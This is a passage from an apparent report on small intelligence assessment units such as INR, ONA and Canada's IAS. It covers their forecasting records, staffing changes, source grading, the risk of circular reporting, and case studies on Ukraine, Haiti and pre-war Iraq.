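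INR's reputation for accuracy comes mainly from cases in which it disagreed with larger agencies and turned out to be right. During the Vietnam War, its analysts used the military's own figures on prisoners, enemy attacks and captured weapons to argue that the war was going worse than defence officials claimed. In May 1973 the bureau judged that fighting between Egypt and Israel would become more likely than not by the autumn if diplomacy made no progress. Egypt and Syria attacked in October. INR's later work on Iraq's nuclear programme and on Ukraine strengthened that reputation.

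The bureau has also made serious mistakes. It did not foresee the Tet offensive of January 1968, in which communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. In 1977 it expected Iran to remain stable under the Shah for years, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. In the 1990s INR wrongly disputed the CIA's conclusion that China was selling M-11 missiles to Pakistan. An intelligence expert told Hess that in an earlier period INR had been "the most wrong" of the agencies on Iraq's weapons programmes.

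Admirers and critics can both list examples like these without saying how many judgements they chose from. Suppose INR dissented 100 times in a decade and was right 40 times. A magazine could fill several pages with the best ten of those 40, even though the other agencies would have been right more often. The Washington Monthly sensibly proposed asking who was right most often, but answered with examples rather than a count.

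Other agencies were too confident of American success in Vietnam and too alarmed by Iraq's nuclear programme, and INR was sceptical in both cases. It was also sceptical about the M-11 sales, but that threat was real. A unit that habitually doubts claims of success and alarming reports will look brilliant when others exaggerate, but it will miss real successes and threats. To show that it could tell true claims from false ones, INR would have to have doubted false claims more often than true ones. The 1973 warning counts in its favour, because INR was then more worried than other agencies. But no American agency, including INR, warned in the last days before the attack that war was imminent.

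How accurate a forecast appears can depend on when it is assessed. Around 2000 the CIA expected North Korea to test an intercontinental missile soon. INR judged in 2001 that the country could threaten the United States within a decade only if it ended its moratorium on long-range flight tests. The magazine counted this as a success for INR in early 2005, when no such test had taken place. In July 2006 North Korea launched a missile of that class, but it failed within a minute, and the country did not fly one successfully until 2017. The CIA's forecast was still too early, but North Korea had ended its moratorium less than six years after INR's judgement, so the case favours INR less clearly than it did in 2005.

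Even a good record would not show that INR's small size was the cause. INR recruits experienced scholars, keeps them for a long time, seats them near their readers and has usually protected those who dissent. A larger agency could adopt all four practices. According to Hess, INR also does little original research and mostly reviews what other agencies have collected and written. Its ability to be a good critic of the CIA's analysis therefore depends on the work of thousands of people at the CIA and elsewhere.

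The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* (2005) describes staffing as both a strength and a challenge. The bureau's analysts had spent longer on their subjects than their counterparts elsewhere, but there were too few of them for the work, and they needed more travel and training to keep their knowledge current. The inspectors praised the bureau's accuracy and its support for dissent, but found that it lacked a process for continually assessing the value of its written products.

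### The case for growing, and what happened at ONA

McCarthy praised small units but criticized INR. A senior diplomat told her that the bureau no longer felt as much a part of policymaking as it once had. She concluded that it still delivered its work much as it had during the Cold War, in printed briefing books or on a highly classified network that most of its readers could not use. INR often could not tell whether anyone had read a paper. Its readers could turn to commercial satellite images and outside investigators whenever INR was slow or told them something unwelcome.

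She blamed this partly on INR's small size and partly on old habits. Her remedy was a separate organisation, free to try new technology and ways of working, so her account on Janes more clearly supports investing in delivery than hiring analysts. If a unit of 200 analysts had an outdated network, it could hire 50 more and its papers could still go unread.

Flood made the most detailed case for more people. He proposed raising ONA's annual budget from A$13.1 million to A$25 million by mid-2007 and its staff from 74 to 145. The extra 71 posts were less of an increase in analysts than the total suggests:

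- 24 would transfer from the foreign ministry with a unit that monitors foreign media and other public sources.
- 18 were for analysts, which would take their number from 39 to 57.
- 10 were for research assistants, who would save analysts' time and might become analysts later.
- Nine were for administration and computing.
- Five were for coordinating the other intelligence agencies.
- Five were for managers, namely one deputy director-general and four branch heads.

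Flood wanted analysts to have time for research, training, testing sources and challenging each other's conclusions, and he wanted ONA to have people to spare in a crisis. He did not want many more reports. He warned that nearly doubling the staff would put at risk the culture that readers valued, and suggested that ONA hire experts to help manage the change. ONA planned to spread the growth over three years, partly because it did not have room for everyone.

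Taylor's *An inflection point for Australian intelligence* (2023) reports that the government accepted all of Flood's recommendations except a new name for ONA. ONA did grow, and in 2015 it had 138 staff, close to Flood's target. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia's new intelligence realm* reported that ONA's successor, the Office of National Intelligence, would eventually have 300 staff, double ONA's size, with a larger analytical arm. The new office also took on more coordination work, so the difference in total staff doesn't directly measure the difference in analytic strength.

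Whether ONA's papers improved is much less clear. Taylor argues that Flood's recommendations on questioning raw reports and their sources had profound and uplifting effects on Australian analysis. He also quotes Carl Ungerer, who wrote in 2008 that Australian intelligence was larger and better resourced but looked and acted much as it had in 2001. Ungerer was mainly concerned with coordination and the division between foreign and domestic intelligence, so both men could be right. Neither compares ONA papers from before and after the expansion.

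The Parliament of Australia's *Prime Minister and Cabinet Portfolio* records that a Senate committee questioned ONA in February 2006 about its growth and about how it encouraged challenge to its assessments. The brief account lists these topics but does not record whether quality had changed. More recently, The Strategist's *Ten issues facing the new director-general of national intelligence* described ONA's successor as still trying to establish itself after seven years, but the comment concerned its leadership of the other agencies, not its papers.

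ONA had a baseline in its 2002–03 survey, in which an average of about 75 percent of customers said it mostly or always met their expectations on qualities such as relevance, timeliness and accuracy. It could have repeated the survey, counted its long-range papers and had outsiders grade old and new reports without seeing the dates. Even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes, because Flood recommended stricter source checks and formal peer review alongside the extra staff. Introducing the new checks in half the branches first would have helped to separate their effect from that of the extra staff.

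The Australian experience is good evidence that a small assessment unit can nearly double in size and survive, but it shows hardly anything about how much the extra staff improved the quality of analysis.

### Cuts and rebuilding at INR

INR went in the opposite direction. On 11 July 2025, the State Department laid off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to an internal notice seen by CNN and cited in Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2025). Including voluntary departures, nearly 3,000 people were leaving. According to the notice, the layoffs were aimed at non-core functions, duplicate offices and places where centralising work would save money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the reorganisation would make the department more efficient and focused.

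The layoffs at INR followed the merger of two of its offices, according to a New York Times report cited by the Kyiv Independent. It was unclear how many analysts were dismissed there in total. Abramson writes that managers had led staff to expect that senior analysts would very likely keep their jobs, and that the department made no clear effort to exempt the bureau.

Three of the six dismissed colleagues he counts worked on Russia's foreign policy. One was the only analyst on relations with the United States, and another had nearly 20 years' experience of Russia's dealings with the Middle East, including Iran. The third had just become the only analyst covering Ukraine's domestic and foreign politics, after many years on other parts of the former Soviet Union. That dismissal left INR without coverage of a country at war, but INR lost less knowledge of Ukraine itself than the post might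 suggest.

The department's claim of duplication is hard to reconcile with Abramson's statement that no two INR portfolios overlapped. Merging two offices can make a manager unnecessary, but the merged office still needs the only expert on a subject. Defenders of the cuts could reply that the CIA also has Russia analysts, so the government still had the expertise. That argument has some merit if INR's job is to supply facts, but it is weaker if INR's job is to challenge the CIA, because the bureau needs its own specialists to recognize when the larger agency is wrong.

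Former officials objected strongly. McCarthy called the firings shortsighted and said they hit a critical capability at the worst possible time. In May 2026, when the department finalised the dismissal of nearly 250 Foreign Service officers, its spokesman Tommy Pigott said the layoffs had not harmed its ability to plan or respond. He called warnings about the loss of experience baseless, according to *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out* (Hansler, 2026). Nearly a dozen former officials told Hansler the opposite. Both sides were talking about the whole department, so their statements are weak evidence about INR's papers.

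The loss of coverage is documented, but neither side has supported its claims about the effect on accuracy. Pigott gave no measurements to support his claim that the department was responding faster, and Abramson gives none for his view that INR's work got worse. Before-and-after figures for the number of papers on Russia, the time INR took to answer questions and how often it challenged other agencies' drafts would at least show what had changed. Testing accuracy would require scored forecasts, which could also show whether senior analysts do better than junior ones.

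INR spent this period without a confirmed head. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Donald Blome had been acting head since February 2025, and the president nominated Vance in January 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee endorsed Vance by nine votes to eight that June, according to its *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting, it backed the nominee for another intelligence agency by 17 to 0.

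Intelligence Online reported in 2026 that INR was starting to restore its analytical capabilities, with a focus on Beijing. In March the State Department advertised a senior post in the bureau's China division, and in May it sought an analyst for Europe and Eurasia. In June it advertised for a senior terrorism analyst (State Department, *Intelligence Research Specialist*, 2026) and a manager of work on energy and economic security (State Department, *Supervisory Intelligence Research Specialist*, 2026).

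These notices show which subjects INR wanted to strengthen, but they are poor evidence of growth. Only department employees could apply for the China and Europe posts, and only people already in INR could apply for the terrorism post. Filling a post this way moves an expert from one job to another. If INR gave the terrorism post to its only specialist on another subject, it would have no specialist on that subject.

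Heckman (2026), in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*, reported in October that the department was also piloting a programme to bring in experienced diplomats from outside, and that employees laid off the year before had had little luck getting rehired. The programme covers the diplomatic service, so it may bring INR few analysts, if any. INR depends on long experience, and rehiring would be the quickest way to restore it. The five senior analysts whom Abramson describes had about 75 years of experience between them, an average of about 15 years, which a newcomer who started in 2026 would not reach until 2041.

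## Combining diplomatic, policy and secret sources

An analyst with 15 years on a country still has to make sense of the morning's reports, which often disagree. In the earlier example of a border crisis between two states, the northern state's deputy foreign minister promised at lunchtime that talks would be held on Monday, but an intercepted order told the same state's army to move fuel and field hospitals. The analyst also has to account for the allied warship and the photographs of reservists on trains.

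### From a question to a judgement

Units differ in how formally they work, but an analyst can get from these four items to an assessment in eight steps.

1. **Frame the question.** "What is happening on the border?" has no wrong answer. "Will the northern army cross the border in the next 30 days?" does have one, once the analyst has decided whether a raid by a single patrol would count.
2. **List rival explanations.** The northern state may be preparing to invade, bluffing to win concessions, holding an exercise or guarding against an attack from the south. With all four written down, it is harder to fit every new report into the one that came to mind first.
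3. **Sort the material.** The analyst separates what somebody saw from what somebody said or concluded. The photographs show reservists on a train, but a caption claiming they are off to war is a journalist's guess.
4. **Grade each source and each report separately.** An honest source can pass on a false story, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth.
5. **Trace each report to its origin.** This means working back to whoever first saw, heard or intercepted the thing reported.
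6. **Weigh the reports.** The analyst asks how much likelier each report would be under one explanation than under another. Reservists on trains fit an invasion, a bluff and an exercise about equally well, so the photographs barely help. Field hospitals help more, because a government that is bluffing would probably save the expense.
7. **Write the judgement.** It should answer the original question, give a likelihood and identify the few reports it depends on.
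8. **Name the gaps.** "We have nothing on what the president has ordered" tells collectors and diplomats what to look for. The analyst should also say what would change the judgement, such as the hospitals going back to barracks.

Weighing the evidence mattered a great deal in late 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. According to The Intercept (2022), Pentagon analysts warned that the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff would require. Russia had withdrawn some of its forces after an earlier build-up that year, which could have been mistaken for a retreat. But it had left other troops and equipment near the border, which made it easier to mobilise quickly later.

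### Grading the source and the report

NATO forces grade raw intelligence with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. They rate the source with a letter and the report with a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
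| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

According to pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a report graded B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the grader doesn't know how reliable the source is or how accurate the information is, while the worst marks are E and 5. In Azizi Search's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, for example, an unverifiable report from a new source is graded F6, and an illogical story from a known liar is graded E5.

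If the deputy foreign minister has misled the embassy before, the ambassador's report of the lunch might get a D3 even though the ambassador is perfectly reliable, because the claim about Monday comes from the deputy minister. Intercepts need similar care. Even if the recording of the fuel order is flawless, the officer speaking could be misinformed or know that foreigners are listening.

The collector usually assigns the grade and the assessor interprets it, and neither is very consistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research in which graders mostly gave matching marks such as A1, B2 or C3, although the two marks are supposed to be independent. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains used the grades of reports about two camps to choose which was more likely to be attacked. They also assigned a probability to each grade. In a third of cases, the two sets of answers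 contradicted each other or were ambiguous. In a 2023 experiment, analysts who judged the same grade twice were less consistent when its two marks conflicted, as in A5 or E1.

The grades are therefore more useful for deciding whom to call than as fixed probabilities in a formula, and it would be a mistake to use a B2 that way. An A5, for example, is a good reason to ask the collector why a completely reliable source has sent something improbable.

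An older NATO standard also caused trouble because its definition of a 5 included reports that conflicted with a target's established pattern. A true report that the pattern had changed could therefore get a poor rating. A rating of 1 can have the opposite problem, overrating a report when the confirmation behind it is weak. If a grader mistakes a copy of a report for a second source, the rating rises from 2 to 1 and the next reader takes the report as confirmed fact.

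### What each kind of source is good for

Diplomats know which officials matter in a capital and can ask them follow-up questions. Michael Vance, the nominee to head INR, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he wanted structured feedback between embassies and analysts, which would make such follow-up routine. But diplomats hear what their hosts want passed on. The deputy foreign minister knew that the ambassador would report the lunch, so the safest conclusion is that the northern government wants foreigners to expect talks. The ambassador could ask where the talks will take place and who will attend, since exact answers would be easy to check and vague ones would make the promise less credible.

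Policy sources are the best guide to what one's own side is about to do, and dates can suggest whether another government is reacting to it. If the northern army began moving fuel the day after it learned about the warship, it may be reacting to the ship. But a plan may not be carried out. The ally's cabinet may cancel the voyage, or the ship may break down. Whoever wrote the note may also have wanted the voyage to happen and described it as more settled than it was. An analyst should check the date of a policy paper and find out who still has to approve the plan.

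Secret intelligence can reveal what a government tries to hide, such as orders, stocks and private doubts. It also has a prestige it doesn't always deserve. People who are paid for information sometimes invent it, and forgeries can circulate widely, as a document about uranium from Niger did before the Iraq war.

A true report may arrive without the context needed to judge it, because the collector has removed details that might expose the source. In November 2021 a US official told two senior Ukrainians visiting the State Department to start digging trenches, according to a Washington Post account reposted by Seenthis. Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister, recalled that they asked for details and got none. The Ukrainians therefore had no way to test the warning, which proved correct.

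Nabih Eldebs, a senior Canadian security official, told the Foreign Interference Commission that intelligence consists of building blocks, and that people who look at one piece in isolation can easily come to different views. Any daily brief made up of three or four striking items carries this risk.

Public material is plentiful, cheap and open to outside checking. It includes leaders' own statements, which analysts with access to secrets can undervalue. In early 2025, INR analysts doubted that Vladimir Putin was willing to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine, citing public remarks in which he stressed "demilitarising" the country. CIA analysts thought President Trump might find openings, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in Ukrainska Pravda's *CIA and US State Department disagreed on Putin's willingness for peace* (2025). The war was still going on when the story came out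 that October, which fits INR's view better. This does not prove INR right or the CIA wrong, because leaders also state tough terms in public as a bargaining position, and the CIA had judged only that an opening was possible.

Public stories can also be planted, or repeated until one story looks like several. A security service might place an article on an obscure website, a local newspaper might copy it, and an embassy might then send it home as local press reporting. When twenty websites carry the same news agency story, together they are no better as evidence than the agency's original.

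### Three reports or one

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the northern army has orders to attack on the 14th. A report then arrives that would appear 60 percent of the time if the army has those orders and 20 percent of the time if it does not. Because the report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true, it multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent.

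Suppose two more reports of the same strength arrive. If all three are independent, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent. If the later two only repeat the first, they would have arrived whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

| Where the three reports came from | Starting from even odds | Starting from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
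| Two separate sources, one of them repeated | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| One source, repeated twice | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |

A unit that mistakes the copies for separate sources will expect to be wrong in about one in 28 such judgements, but it will be wrong in about one in four. If the claim initially looked unlikely, with odds of 1 to 9, the mistake changes the judgement from "probably not" to "probably".

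Two reports are independent here if, once the truth of the claim is known, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. This is stricter than requiring the reports to come from different people. Reports from two officers who have never spoken to each other fail this test if both officers got the date from the same general, and he was lying. Reports from two partner agencies fail it if both agencies studied the same doctored photograph.

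A report that repeats another can still add evidence if someone has checked the story. For example, a partner might receive the first report and confirm that the source was in the right building that day. If that check multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, they rise from 3:1 to 4.5:1, still well below 9:1.

This kind of double counting was easy in the months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how the United States gave intelligence on Russian plans to its allies and released a sanitised version to the public. In January 2022, an analyst in a small allied country might have had an American report, an embassy message about what a European ministry had heard, and a newspaper article quoting officials, all of which could have come from one American disclosure.

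INR's head, Brett Holmgren, said in CBS News' spring 2022 interview *Russia's war in Ukraine* that sharing intelligence had given the coalition "common situational awareness". That was very useful for agreeing on a response, but several governments reading the same reports don't amount to several independent confirmations. Holmgren also said that much of the released material had more than one source, so the Americans may have had evidence that justified their confidence but that a small ally could not see. Russia did invade, so an ally that had counted the same disclosure three times would have been right, but more certain than its own evidence justified.

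### Finding the shared origin

Duplicate reports are rarely easy to recognize, because they arrive days apart, in different formats and from different agencies, and because collectors deliberately disguise their sources. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found in *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* that American clandestine reports before the Iraq war too often described one source in several ways, which led analysts to think they had more corroboration than they did.

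*Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* (Labib, Chakhar and colleagues, 2022) cites time pressure and the mass of data as reasons why analysts judge similar reports differently. Reports also arrive so fast that an analyst who spots an important one may struggle to get it to colleagues. In a small unit, the person who could recognise a source may be nearby but working on something else.

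Circular reporting also tends to go unchecked because it produces reports that agree. Analysts have to find out why reports contradict each other before writing anything, but when reports agree and a deadline is close, most analysts will start writing without checking whether the reports share a source.

Software helps with some of this. Labib and colleagues built a tool that learned how analysts scored intercepted messages for risk, predicted scores for the unread ones and combined the results for the whole team. In trials with volunteers acting as analysts, the tool made the work faster and better. But a risk score doesn't show where a message's contents came from, and three copies of an alarming message could all get high scores.

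Tracing everything is unrealistic. If a full assessment draws on 40 reports and each takes half an hour to trace, the job takes 20 hours. That is nearly three working days, or almost a tenth of the year's writing time for one portfolio in the hypothetical unit of 20 analysts. A quick check on the reports that matter most takes about half an hour, plus the wait for a reply:

- Pick the two or three reports without which the judgement would change.
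- Next to each one, write down who first saw or heard the thing, when, and how the report reached the unit.
- Look for shared oddities, such as the same misspelt name, suspiciously round number or wrong date.
- Ask the collector or partner whether any two come from the same source. An agency can often answer yes or no without identifying anyone.
- If nobody can say, count them as one source, then work out the odds again as if they were separate.

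Counting untraceable reports as one will sometimes undervalue good evidence, so the second calculation matters. The judgement is much the same if the two answers are 75 and 90 percent, but if they are 25 and 75 percent, the reader needs to see both, especially when a missed warning could lead to deaths.

### Would Ukrainians fight?

INR's polling in Ukraine is the best-known recent case of an assessment unit using evidence that was neither secret nor diplomatic. According to The Intercept (2022), US intelligence reports in February 2022 predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two at most. Intercepted communications from a Russian general could help show whether Russia would attack, but they were a poor guide to what people in Kharkiv would do afterwards, which pollsters could at least ask them about.

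Grey Dynamics' *Bureau of Intelligence and Research* gives the usual account, in which INR was the only agency to disagree that Ukraine would fall within days and based its view on polls showing that support for Russia had dropped in the country's eastern regions.

American agencies' expectation of a quick Russian victory in Ukraine is well documented. INR conducts the vast majority of the US government's polling abroad and passes the results to other agencies, according to ClearanceJobs. An Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado in June 2022 reported that US intelligence had reviewed private polling suggesting strong Ukrainian support for resistance. Other agencies therefore probably had access to similar evidence and gave it less weight.

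The claim that INR stood alone is much shakier. When CBS News asked Holmgren what the agencies could have judged better, he said that Ukraine's resistance had been "a bit of a surprise" for the intelligence community and that analysts had assessed Russia's army in conventional terms. His answer did not include polling or a dissent. He may have been avoiding a public quarrel with other agencies or protecting classified papers, so his silence is only weak evidence against the claim.

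It is also unclear what INR would have dissented from. In May 2022 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, testified that there had never been a joint assessment that the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. The Associated Press, in a report carried by North State Journal, noted that this appeared to contradict his earlier testimony.

Public polls from the same period indicate how much this kind of evidence could show. Inquirer's *Ukrainian opinion polls* describes a survey of 2,001 people in the first half of February 2022. Eight percent said they were ready to serve in the armed forces if Russia invaded, 14 percent said they would join volunteer units, and 25 percent said they would help in other ways. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also concluded from polling that Ukrainians' willingness to resist seemed to be growing.

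A country doesn't need most of its people to fight. A pessimist could cite the pre-invasion survey research discussed in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, in which 40 percent of Ukrainians said they would not defend the country. But Ukraine had roughly 30 million adults, so the 22 percent who spoke of joining the army or volunteer units would come to more than six million people. If only one in ten of them meant it, that would still be over 600,000.

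People who answer such polls by phone in peacetime are guessing how they would behave under attack. Researchers writing for PONARS Eurasia warn that Ukrainian polls taken during the war may not represent the whole country, and that people may not say what they think on sensitive questions. An INR poll in areas with strong ties to Russia could have had both problems.

An analyst could also have read the polls correctly, expected fierce resistance and still expected Kyiv to fall, because willingness to fight doesn't guarantee the ability to hold a capital. Kyiv survived partly because the Russian army performed so badly, which no one could have predicted from a survey of Ukrainians. Grey Dynamics adds that INR, too, overestimated Russia's military.

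The same evidence could mislead an analyst asking whether Russia would invade at all, because an invasion looked foolish if Ukrainians were going to resist. European intelligence services thought Putin was largely rational and so doubted that he would try a plan that was likely to fail, according to a Guardian investigation retold by Ukranews. But the Kremlin believed that 90 percent of Ukrainians would welcome an occupation or reluctantly accept it. To predict what leaders will do, an analyst needs to know what they believe, including their mistaken beliefs.

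Russia's own polling could have corrected that belief. In January 2022 a firm with close ties to the FSB, Russia's security service, found that 48 percent of Ukrainians were prepared to defend their country, according to Washington Post reporting retold by Orange News. But Ukrainian and Western officials told the Post that the FSB had kept briefing the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a takeover. Before using this poll alongside the one RUSI discusses, an analyst would have to check that they were separate surveys, since 48 percent willing and 40 percent unwilling could easily be two answers to the same question.

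After American agencies underestimated Ukraine, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers in May 2022 that officials would review how the agencies judge both the will and the capacity to fight, PBS reported. By November 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency had developed a method for analysing the will to fight and was applying it to China, according to Breaking Defense's *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed ‘will to fight’ analysis* (2024). It is not known whether the method predicts better than the old approach, and it is hard to test on China.

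### Would Argentina send troops to Haiti?

In 1994 the United States was preparing to send about 20,000 troops to Haiti to restore Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president, whom the army had overthrown. It wanted other countries to take part. Reporting from the US embassy and the CIA indicated that Argentina would send troops, but an INR analyst judged that it would not.

A single analyst can be right to disagree with two organisations if their reports share a source. Suppose the analyst knew from experience that Argentine governments kept this kind of promise about one time in five, so the odds were 1 to 4. Suppose also that each report was three times as likely to appear if Argentina was going to send troops as if it was not. If the embassy and the CIA had separate sources, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69 percent, and the analyst should have deferred to them. If both had heard it from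 the same few officials in Buenos Aires, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or 43 percent, and "probably not" is the better judgement.

Those figures are invented, and the real case is too poorly documented to provide better ones. The account of it rests on later recollection rather than on the embassy's messages, the CIA's reports or the analyst's paper. Without those documents, we cannot tell whether the embassy and the CIA relied on the same people, or how confident the analyst was.

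Even the outcome is less clear than the story suggests. A 1994 memo from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, stated that Argentina was sending one warship and that some 20 countries had pledged a total of 1,500 troops. The memo argued against the intervention, so its author had reason to make the allies' contributions look small, and it listed what countries had promised, not what they eventually did. If it was right about the warship, the analyst was correct about a contingent of soldiers but would have been wrong to say that Argentina would stay out altogether.

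## Independent judgement of allies' intelligence on Iraq, 2002–2003

Iraq is a much better-documented case than Argentina. In 2002 and early 2003, assessment units in four countries read largely the same reports about Saddam Hussein's weapons and reached different conclusions, and official inquiries later examined many of their papers. The United States, Britain and Australia invaded in March 2003, saying that Iraq had kept weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), while Canada did not take part.

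After the invasion, the three countries sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of at least 1,200 people, to look for the weapons. The WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, compared the group's findings with the American agencies' main joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. It concluded in its *Case Study* that almost everything in the estimate was wrong. The table compares five units' judgements with the group's findings. The British row is based on the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002 and on an assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, for which the Assessments Staff drafts.

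| Unit | Size | Sources | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAS (Canada) | Small; no total for 2002 | Mostly allied reports | No convincing sign of a renewed programme | Any old stocks tiny and probably unusable; no sign of new production | Hardest to judge; smallpox unproven but possible |
| INR (United States) | No total for 2002; 380 positions in 2023 | American collectors and embassies | No compelling case for a rebuilt programme | No recorded dissent from the view that Iraq had weapons and was making more | No recorded dissent from the view that Iraq had weapons and mobile plants |
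| ONA (Australia) | About 60 staff; three or four analysts on Iraq | About 97% allied | No weapon yet; possible in four to six years | Small stocks likely, later near-certain | Hidden agents likely, including a sizeable amount of anthrax; later near-certain |
| DIO (Australia) | 142 analysts; 14 to 19 on Iraq | About 97% allied | No weapon; a crude one by 2006–2008 at worst | Probably a limited stockpile; no known production | Probably some agents; no known production since 1991 |
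| Assessments Staff (Britain) | – | British and American collectors | Iraq sought African uranium; purpose of its aluminium tubes unproven | Old stocks and recent production | Old stocks, recent production and mobile plants |
| **What proved true** | | | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 | A few old munitions; no credible sign of new production | No stockpiles or mobile plants |

No unit got everything right. The American agencies correctly said that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, while IAS thought Iraq's missile tests were essentially within the limits.

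### How Canada came to disagree

IAS first studied American policy, issuing a paper titled *USA/Iraq: Decision Time* on 22 February 2002. By the end of September it had also written about the Bush administration's efforts to build support for a war, the Pentagon's possible strategies and the likely form of the fighting. Analysing a close ally's policy was delicate. One version of an April paper, sent to a restricted list of officials, included two extra paragraphs on why Canada needed its own analysis of its allies' actions. In August the prime minister, Jean Chrétien, also received the Privy Council Office's *Policy on Iraq* (2002), a memorandum on American plans, al-Qaeda and Iraq's weapons that he later quoted at length in his memoirs.

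This work was also useful for judging the weapons claims. An analyst who knows that an ally is seeking support for a war has good reason to check the ally's claims about the enemy's weapons before repeating them.

Canada's agencies finished their joint assessment of those weapons on 30 August 2002, five days after it was requested. It was a typical four pages long, but finishing so quickly was highly unusual. They could work that fast because much of the research already existed. IAS had written an update on the subject in March, and scientists at the Department of National Defence had completed an overview the week before.

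Alan Barnes, who ran IAS's Middle East and Africa division at the time, describes the analysts' reasoning in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. They asked whether Iraq still had weapons from before the 1991 Gulf War and whether it was rebuilding its programmes. They couldn't be certain that Iraq had destroyed all its old weapons, but concluded that any surviving chemical agents or missiles would be very few and probably no longer usable.

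To judge whether Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, the analysts looked for evidence that rebuilding would have left. They reasoned that a serious nuclear programme would need far more equipment and raw material than the scattered items the Americans had pointed to, and that Iraq would struggle to hide all of it. They saw no convincing sign of new chemical weapons production either. They were less sure about biological weapons, because a laboratory is easier to hide and some reports suggested that Iraq might have the smallpox virus. They found no conclusive proof of a smallpox threat but did not dismiss it.

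IAS kept testing that view as new claims appeared. It commented on a speech by Vice President Dick Cheney within nine days, and on the British dossier the day it came out. In February 2003 it reviewed the American evidence on weapons and links to al-Qaeda, and found no credible new intelligence that would change its conclusions.

According to a 2020 Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, Barnes found that allied analysts often expressed doubts in private conversation with the Canadians. The analysts' classified papers were firmer but still qualified, and their governments' public statements had no qualifications. The private doubts made the Canadians more confident and helped show how weak the evidence was, although sceptics may have been readier to confide in a colleague who already shared their doubts.

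Canada's own agencies disagreed about Washington's claims. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which worked closely with American agencies on operations, tended to support them. After IAS objected, CSIS withdrew a report saying that Saddam seemed eager to get nuclear weapons quickly, but the Americans already had a copy. In a paper published in March 2003, *Iraq: No Smoke, No Gun*, defence analysts, some of whom knew the subject from earlier UN inspections, judged that searchers were unlikely to find such weapons.

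According to Barnes, some policy and intelligence officials pressed IAS to change its conclusions, though ministers and their aides did not. These officials wanted assessments closer to the American view because they feared that disagreement would damage military and intelligence ties with the United States. They also asked why anyone should believe the tiny IAS over an intelligence community with vastly greater resources. The question was fair, since the Americans might have had evidence they hadn't shared, but IAS could partly answer it by showing that the evidence the Americans cited did not support their claims.

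To avoid an argument with Washington, IAS marked its Iraq assessments for Canadian readers only. Canada normally shared at least part of almost all its foreign and defence assessments with its partners. Withholding these protected the relationship but prevented doubters in other countries from citing them. The withdrawn CSIS report made matters worse by giving the Americans the impression that Canada agreed with them.

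The officials' fear was partly justified. After Canada announced in March 2003 that it would not join the invasion, the United States sharply reduced the reporting on Iraq that it sent to Ottawa. The cut affected some reports from human sources, while the volume of intercepted communications hardly changed. Washington reversed it after several months, once the problems with the pre-war intelligence had become clearer. A small unit that relies on an ally can therefore lose some reporting for disagreeing, but the trigger here was Canada's decision about the war rather than an IAS paper.

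IAS probably did not decide Canada's policy. Sayle (2010) argues in *But he has nothing on at all!* that Chrétien made up his mind early and that advice from diplomats and intelligence officials only reinforced his view. Chrétien recalled telling President George W. Bush in September 2002 that the evidence was "very shaky", which suggests he had at least taken in the analysts' assessments.

Most of this account depends on Barnes, who is not a neutral witness because he was the lead drafter of 21 IAS papers on Iraq and supervised 20 others. He interviewed 11 managers and analysts who had worked on the Canadian assessments. The government has released those assessments only in part, so he had to reconstruct many key judgements from memories. The dated titles of the papers and Chrétien's recollection support his claim that Canadian analysts were sceptical before the war, but they are much weaker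 evidence of exactly how confident IAS was or how it worded its doubts about biological weapons.

### INR on the tubes and the uranium

INR disagreed from inside the American system. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. It argued that the tubes could be used in centrifuges and that Iraq had specified much greater precision than an ordinary rocket would need.

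The Department of Energy, which had the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. INR accepted the department's view.

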